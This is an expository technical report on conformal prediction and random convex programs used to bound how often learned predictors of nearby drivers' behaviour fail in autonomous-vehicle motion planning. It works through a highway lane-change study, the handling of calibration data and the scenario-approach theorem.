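# Conformal prediction and random convex programs for safety guarantees in planning around people

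## What is being guaranteed, and what the guarantee needs

Conformal prediction and random convex programs are mathematical methods for putting a proven limit on how often a prediction fails. Engineers of robots and self-driving cars apply them to learned models that forecast what nearby people will do over the next few seconds. With either method, the engineer compares a trained model's forecasts with recorded behaviour not used in training, then adjusts the range of behaviour the forecasts cover until a theorem bounds the share of future cases in which a person does something outside that range.

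A car on a highway has to change lanes while a human-driven car travels just behind it in the target lane. The first car's software must predict what that driver might do in the next three seconds. If it assumes a single future, in which the neighbour holds its speed and lane, the cars may collide if the driver speeds up to close the gap. Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020) call an assumption of this kind "obviously too optimistic" in *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*, a highway-driving study that applied both methods to one model.

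The software could instead allow for everything the neighbouring car is physically able to do. Suppose that car is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 m/s², speed up at 3 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 3 m/s². After three seconds it could be anywhere from 36 metres behind to 13.5 metres ahead of where it would have been at constant speed, and it could have moved sideways by more than three lanes. In ordinary traffic, hardly any gap is large enough to allow for all these positions. In *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, a survey of 138 works, Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026) report that planners which weigh risk may become overly conservative when predictions are uncertain. They also list the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot finds every path unsafe and stops.

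A prediction set with a known miss rate lies between these extremes. It leaves out the swerve across three lanes if drivers in the neighbour's situation almost never do that, and its miss rate, say 1%, is how often the driver will do something outside the set. If the planned path stays clear of the whole set and the car follows the path, the car and the neighbour can collide in those three seconds only if the driver does something outside the set. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies the same approach indoors. Its method uses camera images to produce a set for each joint of a person's body at each future time step, and passes the sets to a robot's safety system.

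The *controlled vehicle* is the car or robot whose motion the software plans, and an *uncontrolled agent* is a person, or a vehicle with a human driver, that shares the space. The *predictor* is the learned model that forecasts what an uncontrolled agent may do. Its *prediction set* contains the future positions or trajectories that count as possible after calibration, and a *miss* is a case in which the agent does something outside that set. The *calibration set* consists of N recorded cases that engineers keep out of training and use only to set the predictor's thresholds, the cut-offs that determine which futures enter the prediction set. Cases are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) when they all come from one distribution and knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. They are *exchangeable*, a weaker condition, when reordering them leaves their joint distribution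 unchanged. Lane changes drawn at random from a finite archive without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, since each draw changes what remains. In *model predictive control* (MPC), the planning method in the highway study, the software optimises a short path, carries out its first step, then plans again.

### Two forms of guarantee

The calibration cases are a sample, and a different sample would have produced different thresholds. The miss rate therefore depends on which calibration set D the engineer happened to collect. Write V(D) for the probability that a predictor calibrated on D misses on a new case from the same distribution. The *average guarantee*, which statisticians call marginal coverage, is

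E[V(D)] ≤ ε.

In words, the miss rate is at most ε on average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. The *high-confidence guarantee* is

P(V(D) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − β.

With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set, the miss rate for that set is at most ε.

A small example shows how the two guarantees differ. Suppose each recorded case receives a *nonconformity score*, which measures how badly the forecast fitted what happened. The engineer has 99 calibration cases and includes in the prediction set every future that scores no worse than the worst of them. If there are no ties, a new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the worst and falling outside the set. The average guarantee therefore holds with ε = 1%.

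For a particular set of 99 calibration cases, the true miss rate can be above 1%. Let s be the score that exactly 1% of all future cases exceed. The miss rate is above 1% whenever all 99 calibration scores fall below s, which happens with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%, if the cases are independent. By the same reasoning, the miss rate is above 2% for 13.5% of calibration sets and above 4.6% for just under 1% of them. The same threshold therefore gives a miss rate of 1% on average and at most 4.6% with 99% confidence. To claim at most 1% with 99% confidence, still using the worst calibration score as the threshold, the engineer would need 459 cases.

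*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general law behind these figures. For i.i.d. cases without ties, and with ε chosen so that ε(N + 1) is a whole number, 1 − V(D) follows a Beta distribution with mean 1 − ε and variance ε(1 − ε)/(N + 2). At ε = 1%, the standard deviation is about one percentage point for N = 99 and a tenth of a point for N = 9,999. With ε fixed, more data therefore brings the two guarantees together. But if an engineer uses the extra data to lower ε to 1/(N + 1), the smallest value the calibration set can support, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds ε remains about 37% however large N is.

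Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, illustrate the averaging with a simulated robot that must reach two places it can locate only through noisy sensors. They sought a bound on the sensor error that would hold 95% of the time, and ran the calibration 500 times, each time with fresh calibration data and a fresh test case. The bound held in 96.3% of the repeats with 100 calibration cases, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000, which is consistent with a guarantee that holds on average over calibrations. A manufacturer, however, may calibrate once and install the same thresholds in every car, so an unlucky calibration sample affects the whole fleet until someone recalibrates. The high-confidence form seems more relevant for that use, though the average form is still common in new work. For example, the guarantee for the planner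 in *JEPA-Shield* (2026) is marginal over exchangeable trajectories.

Exchangeable cases are enough for the average guarantee, but the high-confidence guarantee needs i.i.d. cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the distribution of calibration scores must approach the true score distribution as N grows, which exchangeability alone does not ensure.

Driving data may not satisfy even the weaker condition. Short windows from the same drive share a driver, a road and the weather, so a thousand of them carry much less information than a thousand windows from separate drives. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) addresses this by treating a whole driving session as one case and scoring it by its worst window. The guarantee then applies to new sessions, and N is the number of sessions.

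Neither form guarantees a miss rate of at most 1% in every kind of situation. Suppose merges make up 5% of cases, and the predictor misses in 20% of merges and never elsewhere. The overall miss rate is 1%, so the guarantee holds, even though the miss rate in merges is 20 times higher.

### Why calibrate instead of bounding the whole network

Statistical learning theory has an older way to bound errors on new data, the *generalisation bound*. It limits the error on new cases by the error on the training cases plus a term for the model's complexity, which shrinks as the training set grows. The classical measure of complexity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for four. A bound of this type is loose because it covers every model in the class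 at once, including all the networks that training would never produce.

It is easy to estimate how loose the bound is. According to *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least the number of its parameters. It can be much larger. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that it grows roughly as W·L·log W for networks with W parameters in L layers of piecewise-linear units, a very common design.

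Suppose a small network has 10,000 parameters and 140,000 training cases, about the number of trajectory segments that Chen and colleagues extracted from highway recordings. If we assume a low VC dimension d of 10,000 and ignore the bound's constants and logarithms, the complexity term is √(d/m), where m is the number of training cases. This equals 0.27, so the true error could be 27 percentage points above the training error. If the network makes no training errors, the term falls to d/m, or 7%. Both figures are too large for a target error of 1% or less.

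The bound is weaker for larger networks. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) reports that the VC dimension of modern networks typically exceeds the number of training examples, which makes the bound *vacuous*, meaning that it rules nothing out. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misclassify fewer than 500% of new images.

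Chen and colleagues rejected VC bounds partly for this coarseness and partly because the VC dimension of a network is hard to compute. They also cared more about limiting misses than false alarms, a reason that would remain even if the bounds were tight. A miss affects safety, whereas a false alarm (a future the predictor wrongly treats as possible) only makes the car more cautious.

Newer theory has narrowed the gap. The 2017 work on nonvacuous bounds used the PAC-Bayes approach to obtain meaningful bounds for networks with millions of parameters. This approach bounds the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution over parameters. But the best bounds of this kind are still significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary train-test split, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026).

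Held-out data avoid the difficulty. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) states that "one can always bound the population loss using a *validation set*". The standard version of the bound, which *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) to the error on m held-out cases and holds with probability 1 − δ. With 10,000 held-out cases and 99% confidence, this adds 1.6 percentage points. The formula does not include the number of parameters, because the network was fixed before anyone looked at the held-out cases.

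A test of this kind only measures a network's miss rate. Calibration uses the held-out cases to choose thresholds that bring the miss rate down to a target. The simple bound then no longer applies directly, because the thresholds depend on the same data that would test them. But there are few thresholds. The highway study has 17, one for each typical trajectory, and many applications of conformal prediction have only one. Conformal prediction and random convex programs provide theorems for this case, where the network stays fixed and the engineer fits only the thresholds. The guarantee still holds if the network is badly trained, but the prediction sets become large and restrict how the car can move.

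### History and order of work

Conformal prediction came out of statistics and machine learning. Angelopoulos and colleagues relate it to the tolerance regions that Samuel Wilks described in 1941, and date its earliest form to a 1998 paper by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik. Vovk had been a student of the probabilist Andrei Kolmogorov, and according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Kolmogorov's theory of random sequences led Vovk toward exchangeability and its role in prediction. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced *split* conformal prediction, which keeps training and calibration data apart. This form suits neural networks because the network needs training only once.

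Random convex programs came from control engineering. A designer may want a controller that works for every value of some uncertain quantity, such as the load on a machine, which can impose infinitely many constraints. The designer can instead sample N values at random, impose only the N corresponding constraints, and ask how likely the solution is to violate the constraint from a new sample. This question has a precise answer when the objective and the constraints are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that any local optimum is a global one).

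Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi published on uncertain convex programs in 2005 and on what they named the scenario approach in 2006. In 2008, Campi and Simone Garatti described exactly how the violation probability is distributed. The highway study relies on Calafiore's *Random convex programs*, published in 2010. These dates come from the bibliographies of *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013) and *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016).

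The optimisers' term "violation probability" and the statisticians' term "miscoverage" both correspond to the miss rate in this report. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, established what they believe to be the first formal connection between the two theories. Either theory can provide both forms of guarantee, so readers can't tell from the method's name which form a published figure takes.

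The steps are much the same for either method. The engineer first prepares the data, deciding what counts as one case and how to split the cases between training and calibration. These choices determine what the theorem covers. The engineer then calibrates the thresholds and passes the prediction sets to a planner such as MPC. The whole system still has to be verified, because a limit on misses does not by itself limit collisions. Once the vehicle is in use, someone has to watch for *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions that produced the calibration data and those on the road, including changes that the vehicle itself causes in how people drive around it. The engineer can judge whether the resulting number is small enough for the purpose only after these steps.

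## Preparing the predictor and the calibration data

Before calibrating anything, the engineer decides what the predictor outputs, what counts as a miss and which recordings serve as cases.

### From traffic recordings to 17 manoeuvres

Chen and colleagues used data from the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) programme, a US government project that filmed traffic from tall buildings and extracted each vehicle's path from the video. They cut more than 140,000 three-second trajectory segments from the recordings of the US-101 highway in Los Angeles.

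Describing three seconds of motion in a plane at ten positions a second takes 60 numbers, and a network that has to describe a region of 60-dimensional space is very hard to train. Chen and colleagues instead gave their network a short list of *base trajectories*, an idea they adapted from an earlier predictor, CoverNet. The network only has to indicate which of these trajectories are possible in a given scene.

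To build the menu, they placed an ellipse around each position of a candidate trajectory. A second trajectory is close to the candidate if it stays inside the ellipses at every sampling time. A set B of base trajectories covers the data Ω if

for every x in Ω there is a b in B with ‖x − b‖ ≤ r,

where the norm measures distance relative to the shape of the ellipses and r is a chosen tolerance. Finding the smallest such set is an NP-hard problem, so they used a greedy algorithm. An algorithm of this kind picks the segment that is close to the most others, removes everything it covers and repeats until nothing remains. It needed 17 base trajectories.

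Each base trajectory records a vehicle's deviation from the position it would have reached by continuing forward at its current speed. At constant speed, a car at 20 m/s covers 60 metres in three seconds and a car at 30 m/s covers 90. If both brake at 1 m/s², each falls 4.5 metres short. Their raw positions differ by 30 metres, but their deviations are identical, so one base trajectory represents both.

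This representation depends on the measured speed, and NGSIM speeds are noisy. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, found that the recorded speeds cluster at values about 0.7 m/s apart, which doesn't happen in real traffic. An error of half that spacing, about 0.35 m/s, shifts the constant-speed reference by about a metre after three seconds. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which introduced drone recordings of German highways, notes that raw NGSIM trajectories also contain false collisions. A miss rate calibrated on such data counts misses caused by tracking errors as well as those caused by unexpected driving.

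Smoothing reduces the noise but can put future measurements into the predictor's input. Thiemann and colleagues average each speed with those up to three seconds before and after it. This is harmless in a study of traffic flow, but in a predictor's input it would reveal part of the three seconds that the predictor is supposed to forecast. Input features should therefore use only past measurements, as the software in a moving car must.

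### Features, labels and training

The network's input is a list of 21 numbers that describe the scene around the vehicle whose motion it predicts. Four of them are the vehicle's speed, its distance from the lane centre, the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. Another 16 give the longitudinal gap, lateral gap, speed and length of the nearest vehicle at the left front, left rear, right front and right rear. The last is the vehicle's own length. Empty positions take default values, so the list has the same length in any traffic. Because neighbours are arranged by position, the order in which the software lists them does not affect the input.

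These features describe a single instant, without turn signals or past motion, so a driver drifting towards the lane line looks the same as one holding steady at that offset. The prediction set has to allow for both.

For each segment, the 17 base trajectories receive one of three labels:

- 1 for the base trajectory nearest to what the driver did.
- 0 for any other base trajectory that would not cause a collision if the surrounding vehicles held their speeds.
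- 0̄ for any other base trajectory that would cause a collision under the same assumption.

A zero does not mean that a manoeuvre was impossible. A driver who stayed in lane may have had room to change lanes, but the recording shows only what the driver chose. The network has two hidden layers and gives each base trajectory a score yᵢ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss

J = Σᵢ [ w₁·1{zᵢ = 1}·max(0, γ₁ − yᵢ) + w₀·1{zᵢ = 0}·max(0, yᵢ − γ₂) + w₀̄·1{zᵢ = 0̄}·max(0, yᵢ − γ₂) ],

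where zᵢ is the label, 1{·} equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants between 0 and 1. The weight w₀̄ is larger than w₀, so the network pays more for wrongly accepting a manoeuvre that leads to a collision.

The weights determine how rare a manoeuvre can be before the network scores it low. Suppose γ₁ is greater than γ₂ and drivers in a scene choose manoeuvre i with probability p. Between γ₂ and γ₁, each unit increase in the score reduces one part of the expected loss by p·w₁ and increases the other by (1 − p)·w₀. The best score is therefore γ₁ if p exceeds w₀/(w₀ + w₁), and γ₂ if p is below it. With w₁ equal to 99 and w₀ equal to 1, the cutoff is 1%. If w₀̄ is 5, the cutoff for colliding manoeuvres rises to 4.8%. The higher cutoff keeps implausible crashes out of the prediction set, but it also lowers the scores of reckless cut-ins, which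 a planner particularly needs to account for. Calibration has to compensate by lowering the thresholds.

Chen and colleagues wanted a set of manoeuvres because people behave inconsistently in the same scene, so even the best single guess will often be wrong. They also needed complete three-second trajectories. A model that predicts only a driver's next action is difficult to combine with MPC, because the driver's later actions depend on future scenes, which depend on what the controlled vehicle does. With a fixed set of trajectories, the planner can check its path against each one. In classification terms, a miss is a false negative and a false alarm is a false positive.

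### What counts as a miss

In the highway study's theorem, a miss occurs when the calibrated predictor rejects the base trajectory nearest to the driver's actual path. This can happen even when the driver stays in the predicted region, because the path may lie within the tolerance of another base trajectory that the predictor accepted, and the planner will then have allowed for it. The driver can also leave the region without a miss. If a new driver's path is far from all 17 base trajectories, the driver is outside every ellipse, but the theorem counts no miss as long as the predictor accepts the nearest trajectory.

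Other projects may prefer a different output. The table gives a natural definition of a miss for each of the common types.

| Predictor's output | Score for a recorded case | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finite set of trajectories | How low the network rates the nearest base trajectory | The calibrated set excludes that trajectory |
| Point forecast with a radius | Distance from the forecast to the true position | The true position is outside the circle |
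| Gaussian distribution | Distance from the mean, scaled by the predicted spread in each direction | The true position is outside the ellipse |
| Samples from a generative model | Distance from the true path to the nearest sample | No sample is within the calibrated distance |

A point forecast with a radius is the simplest to build because any existing forecaster will do, but the circle can become very large. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) used nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving, to calibrate a forecaster that assumes constant speed and heading. The radius grew from about 1 metre after half a second to about 27 metres after six seconds. The circles still contained a car that turned when the forecast went straight, but a planner could hardly avoid a region about 54 metres across.

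A Gaussian predictor can give a wide ellipse in one scene and a narrow one in another. If outcomes follow the predicted two-dimensional Gaussian, the ellipse at three standard deviations contains about 99% of them. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) found that such ellipses from a widely used model, Social-LSTM, contained only about 89% of true positions, averaged over four pedestrian datasets. After training with a new loss function that rewards correct confidence levels, the same network's ellipses contained about 94%.

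Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues prefer this kind of training to conformal calibration, which needs separate data and does not improve the shape of the regions. But an ellipse that should miss 1% of positions and misses about 6% still needs correction, and an engineer can calibrate the ellipses after training. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, trained a network to predict the ellipses and then used 685 held-out highD cases to rescale them. The rescaled ellipses from their two versions contained 95.4% and 95.7% of test positions, against a target of 95%.

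Samples suit situations where a person may do one of several distinct things. In the more accurate of Chugh and Dorn's two versions, the nearest of 80 sampled trajectories ended 0.33 metres from the true position on average, compared with 1.49 metres for the mean forecast. The planner has to keep clear of all 80, though, because nobody knows in advance which will be nearest. The engineer must fix the number of samples before calibration, since the distance to the nearest one depends on how many there are.

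The definition must also specify the time span. Chugh and Dorn calibrate each time step separately, so their 95% applies to one step at a time. If each of a forecast's ten steps has a 5% miss rate, the chance of at least one miss along the trajectory could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A planner that must avoid a person for the whole period needs a score based on the worst step. Forecasting papers also use "miss rate" for the share of forecasts that end more than a fixed distance from the truth. Chugh and Dorn report a 1% miss rate by that definition, with a distance of 2 metres, although 4.6% of positions fall outside the same model's calibrated regions.

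Sometimes the predictor returns nothing, for example because the tracker lost the person. Deleting such cases from the calibration data would limit the guarantee to people the tracker can follow. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) gives a missing or invalid prediction an infinite score during calibration. During operation, the prediction set becomes the entire plane if the prediction is invalid.

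### Keeping the calibration data separate

A network usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so thresholds based on training cases would be too strict and the true miss rate would exceed the bound. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) therefore excludes every training residual from the calibration set.

The highway study did not fully separate its training and calibration data, because its 17 base trajectories cover the whole dataset, including the part used for calibration. Every calibration case is therefore within the tolerance of some base trajectory, but a new case might not be. The effect is probably small, because there are so few base trajectories and so many segments. An engineer can remove it by choosing the base trajectories from the training data alone and counting any calibration case outside the tolerance as a miss.

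Model selection is another form of reuse. If an engineer tries several networks on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smallest prediction sets, the choice favours a network that happened to do well on those cases. Chugh and Dorn avoided this by splitting their validation set into 686 cases for validation and 685 for calibration. If data are too scarce to split, the engineer can compare networks on the calibration set and accept lower confidence. If ten networks are fixed in advance and each has a high-confidence guarantee at β = 1%, all ten guarantees hold together with probability at least 90%, so the engineer may choose any of them at β = 10%.

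One calibration set usually serves for every later prediction, which is why *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses the high-confidence form.

Rebalancing the data changes the mix of cases to which the guarantee applies. Most highway driving is lane-keeping, and *X-TRACK* (2025) took equal numbers of each type of manoeuvre to avoid biasing the network towards lane-keeping. This reduced the NGSIM data to 2,337 scenarios. Chugh and Dorn prepared their highD data in a similar way, so their 95% guarantee applies to the balanced mixture. Suppose a predictor misses 3% of lane changes and 0.1% of other cases. Its miss rate is 1.55% if the two are equally common, but about 0.25% on a road where lane changes make up 5% of cases. Balanced data may help in training, but calibration cases should follow the proportions that the vehicle will meet.

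### Dependence between cases

The highway study's theorem assumes that the calibration cases are i.i.d., but they come from a narrow source. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), the cameras covered 640 metres of one road for 45 minutes, from 7:50 to 8:35 a.m. on 15 June 2005, while congestion built up. Thiemann and colleagues report that 6,101 vehicles passed through.

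That makes about 23 segments per vehicle. If the segments do not overlap, they add up to 69 seconds, long enough to travel 640 metres at 33 km/h. That is a plausible average speed in congested traffic, so the 140,000 segments may be little more than each vehicle's whole passage cut into consecutive pieces. On the same assumption, the recording contains only 900 three-second periods, with about 155 vehicles in view during each.

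Segments from one vehicle share a driver, and a single wave of braking can affect dozens of vehicles at once. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for dependence within a group, such as the segments from one vehicle. If each of N cases belongs to a group of m, and misses within a group have correlation ρ, an average over the cases is about as precise as one over

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With N = 140,000 and m = 23, this gives about 44,000 for ρ = 0.1, 12,000 for ρ = 0.5 and 6,100 for ρ = 1. Dependence between vehicles would lower these numbers further. For a claim about mornings on this highway in general, the recording is a single case.

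How much this weakens a guarantee depends on the guarantee's form. The guarantee on average coverage degrades gradually. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proved that it holds approximately for processes in which distant points are nearly independent. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) simulated a series in which each error shares noise with the t errors before it. With n calibration points, the loss of coverage appeared to be proportional to t/n, and they proved a bound of this kind for a broad class of processes. For t = 100 and n = 10,000, t/n is 1%. A coverage loss of one percentage point would hardly matter for a target miss rate of 10% but could double a miss rate of 1%, and the highway study's bounds are well below 1%. The sharpest results also require that the process's statistics stay constant over time, but traffic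 on US-101 was becoming congested.

Less theory supports using the high-confidence bound from random convex programs on dependent data. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) extended several learning bounds to dependent data but not this one, because its proof relies heavily on independence. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for such programs, still states the theory for i.i.d. data. If the 23 segments from each vehicle were exact copies of one another, the correct bound would be the one for a calibration set 23 times smaller.

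Dependence between the training and calibration sets causes a separate problem. If one vehicle contributes segments to both, the network may do better on the calibration cases than on new vehicles. *Protocol before progress* (2026) measured this effect with ships by retraining each predictor on several splits of the same voyages. When the training and test sets shared vessels, models that used absolute positions had much lower errors, because their training data included those vessels' routes. Models that used only relative motion improved little. The highway study's features are mostly relative, but they include the vehicle's length, which is the same in all its segments and could help a network recognise it.

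Splitting by vehicle removes this overlap. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) splits NGSIM and highD this way, assigning all time windows from one group of physical trajectories to the same subset. If the data are split by time instead, Barber and Pananjady's analysis suggests leaving a gap between the training and calibration periods, because the first points after training may depend strongly on the trained model. On US-101, a vehicle stays in view for about a minute, so a shorter gap would leave some vehicles in both sets.

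Splitting the data by vehicle still leaves many related segments within the calibration set. The simplest remedy is to draw one segment at random from each vehicle, which would reduce the US-101 data to at most 6,101 cases, shared between training and calibration. The result then depends partly on which segments are drawn. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018), repeating the draw and combining the results gave more reproducible prediction sets of about the same size.

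Another method keeps every segment but gives each vehicle equal weight. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) worked out the weights for conformal prediction in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. With K calibration vehicles, each receives a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its segments, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − ε. The average guarantee then holds for a random segment from a new vehicle if the vehicles are exchangeable and the segments within each vehicle are too. Since segments come in time order, this guarantee is for a randomly chosen moment in the vehicle's passage. The smallest miss rate that gives a finite threshold is 1/(K + 1), however many segments each vehicle has.

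When the miss rate at a random moment is 1%, the chance of at least one miss per vehicle can be much higher. Over 23 segments, it would be about 21% if misses were independent. Scoring each group by its worst segment bounds the chance of any miss in the group, but makes the prediction sets larger. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* scores driving sessions this way, but its experiment used only one planning moment from each of 300 sessions, so each session's worst score was its only score.

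None of these methods makes vehicles in the same traffic jam independent. The engineer needs data from separate days or sites to get independent samples, and public datasets cover few of them. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) splits highD by location, with four sites for training and two for testing. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes work on learned road maps in which performance dropped significantly once the training and test areas no longer overlapped.

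Two sites are far too few for calibration, though they are enough for a test. If each site or day counts as one case, claiming a failure rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence takes 459 separate sites or days. A more realistic plan with the NGSIM data is to calibrate on one segment per US-101 vehicle and state that the bound assumes independent vehicles in similar traffic. The thresholds can then be checked on I-80 near San Francisco, where the programme recorded another 5,648 vehicles in April 2005.

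## Setting thresholds with a random convex program

Once the network is trained, the engineer has to choose the score below which the planner may ignore a manoeuvre. Chen and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem, raising the thresholds as far as they can without excluding anything that a driver in the calibration set did. A theorem about such problems then bounds the miss rate on new cases.

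### The program and the theorem

Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, studies problems of the form

minimise a·x over x in Ω, subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Here x is a list of d numbers the engineer chooses, a·x is a fixed linear objective to minimize, and Ω is a fixed, bounded convex set. Each δᵢ is a randomly sampled case that adds one constraint, which must be convex in x. The form also covers cases that impose several convex constraints, because their maximum is a single convex constraint. It covers nonlinear convex objectives too, because one extra variable makes them linear.

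A *support constraint* is a sampled constraint whose removal would lower the optimal cost. For example, a marble at the lowest point of a two-dimensional valley with many straight walls rests on at most two of them, and removing any other wall would not move it. A program with d variables has at most d support constraints if it has a solution, and at most d + 1 if the constraints may contradict each other. *Helly's dimension*, ζ, is the largest number of support constraints a given program can have, ignoring events of probability zero.

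If x is a list of thresholds and each constraint requires the prediction set to contain what one driver did, the probability that a new case violates its constraint is the miss rate V(D). The theorem is

P(V(D) > ε) ≤ Φ(ε, ζ − 1, N), where Φ(ε, k, N) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ

and C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from N. The function Φ is a binomial tail, the probability of at most k successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability ε. If the right-hand side is at most β, the engineer has a high-confidence guarantee. The formula contains neither the distribution of the cases nor any property of the network.

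Besides convexity and i.i.d. cases, the theorem assumes that the optimum is unique and that the support constraints alone determine it. A tie-breaking rule can ensure uniqueness. The second assumption can fail when cases repeat exactly, because removing one copy of a constraint leaves the other in place. Calafiore explains that the bound still holds if tiny perturbations can separate the copies without increasing Helly's dimension.

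Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, had already proved the bound, with d in place of ζ, for programs that always have a solution. They also stated it for programs that may have none, and Calafiore found a counterexample. Suppose x is a single number to be minimized, and each case requires either x ≥ 1 or −2 ≤ x ≤ −1, with equal probability. Two cases impose the same requirement half the time. A solution then exists, and a new case violates it with probability 0.5. So there is a 50% chance of a solution whose violation probability exceeds 0.4, but the formula with d = 1 allows only 0.6², or 36%. Using d + 1 in place of d corrects the error. The problem doesn't arise when setting thresholds, because low enough thresholds satisfy every constraint.

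### Why only support constraints matter

If the engineer deletes every constraint except the support constraints, the solution stays the same. The deleted cases did not affect the solution, so they act as a test that it has passed. But nobody knows which cases will be the support constraints until all the data are in.

Campi and Garatti account for this exactly when there are always d support constraints:

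1. Take any d cases and solve the program with these alone. Let α be the violation probability of the solution, and F(α) the distribution of α over random draws of the d cases.
2. These d cases are the support constraints of the full program if the other N − d cases all satisfy their constraints at this solution. For a given α, that has probability (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.
3. There are C(N, d) groups of d cases. All are equally likely to be the support constraints, and exactly one group is. Therefore C(N, d) ∫₀¹ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ dF(α) = 1 for every N ≥ d.
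4. The only distribution that satisfies all these equations is F(α) = αᵈ.
5. Keeping only the part of the integral with α > ε gives P(V(D) > ε) = C(N, d) ∫ₑ¹ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ d·αᵈ⁻¹ dα, with lower limit ε. Repeated integration by parts turns this into Φ(ε, d − 1, N).

In the fourth step, if d = 1 and one case sets the threshold, that case is equally likely to rank anywhere among future cases, so the miss rate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

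Campi and Garatti illustrate the result with 1,650 random points in a plane and the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. The strip has three parameters, which are its slope, height and width. With confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵, it contains at least 99% of the distribution that produced the points. The earlier bound on the probability of failure, C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ, is 48.4 here, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

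Some programs have fewer support constraints than variables. For example, finding the smallest circle around a set of points involves three variables, but two points at opposite ends of a diameter may be enough to fix the circle. Calafiore handles such programs by labeling the cases at random and using the labels to choose extra cases until there are ζ in total. The modified program satisfies the formula exactly, and its violation probability is at least as high as the original's, so the formula is an upper bound for the original program.

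### From one threshold to seventeen

With one threshold, ζ = 1 and the bound reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ. This gives the earlier figure of 459 cases for a miss rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence.

Seventeen thresholds can have 17 support constraints, so the condition becomes Φ(0.01, 16, N) ≤ 0.01, which requires about 2,800 cases. In that many cases, an event with a 1% probability should occur about 28 times and has a 1% chance of occurring 16 times or fewer.

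Setting 17 thresholds together thus takes only about six times as many cases as setting one. Treating them as 17 separate programs would take many more. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) combines M programs in this way, and the confidence falls from 1 − β to 1 − Mβ. To keep the total miss rate at 1% with 99% confidence, the engineer could allow each threshold a seventeenth of the 1% miss rate and a seventeenth of the 1% chance of failure, which would take about 12,600 cases.

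Greater confidence is cheap. Lowering β from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises the requirement for 17 thresholds from about 2,800 to 5,400 cases. Reducing ε is expensive, because N grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. Calafiore also gives a formula that needs no numerical search,

N ≥ (2/ε)(ζ − 1 + ln(1/β)),

but it asks for more data than necessary. For 17 thresholds it gives 4,122 cases.

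### Post-bloating

Chen and colleagues call their procedure *post-bloating*, because it enlarges the prediction sets after training. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the network on the training set and freeze it.
3. Run the network on each calibration case and record its score for the base trajectory nearest to the driver's actual path. Ignore the other 16 scores.
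4. For each base trajectory i, set the threshold cᵢ to the lowest score recorded for it.
5. In use, include base trajectory i in the prediction set whenever its score yᵢ is at least cᵢ.

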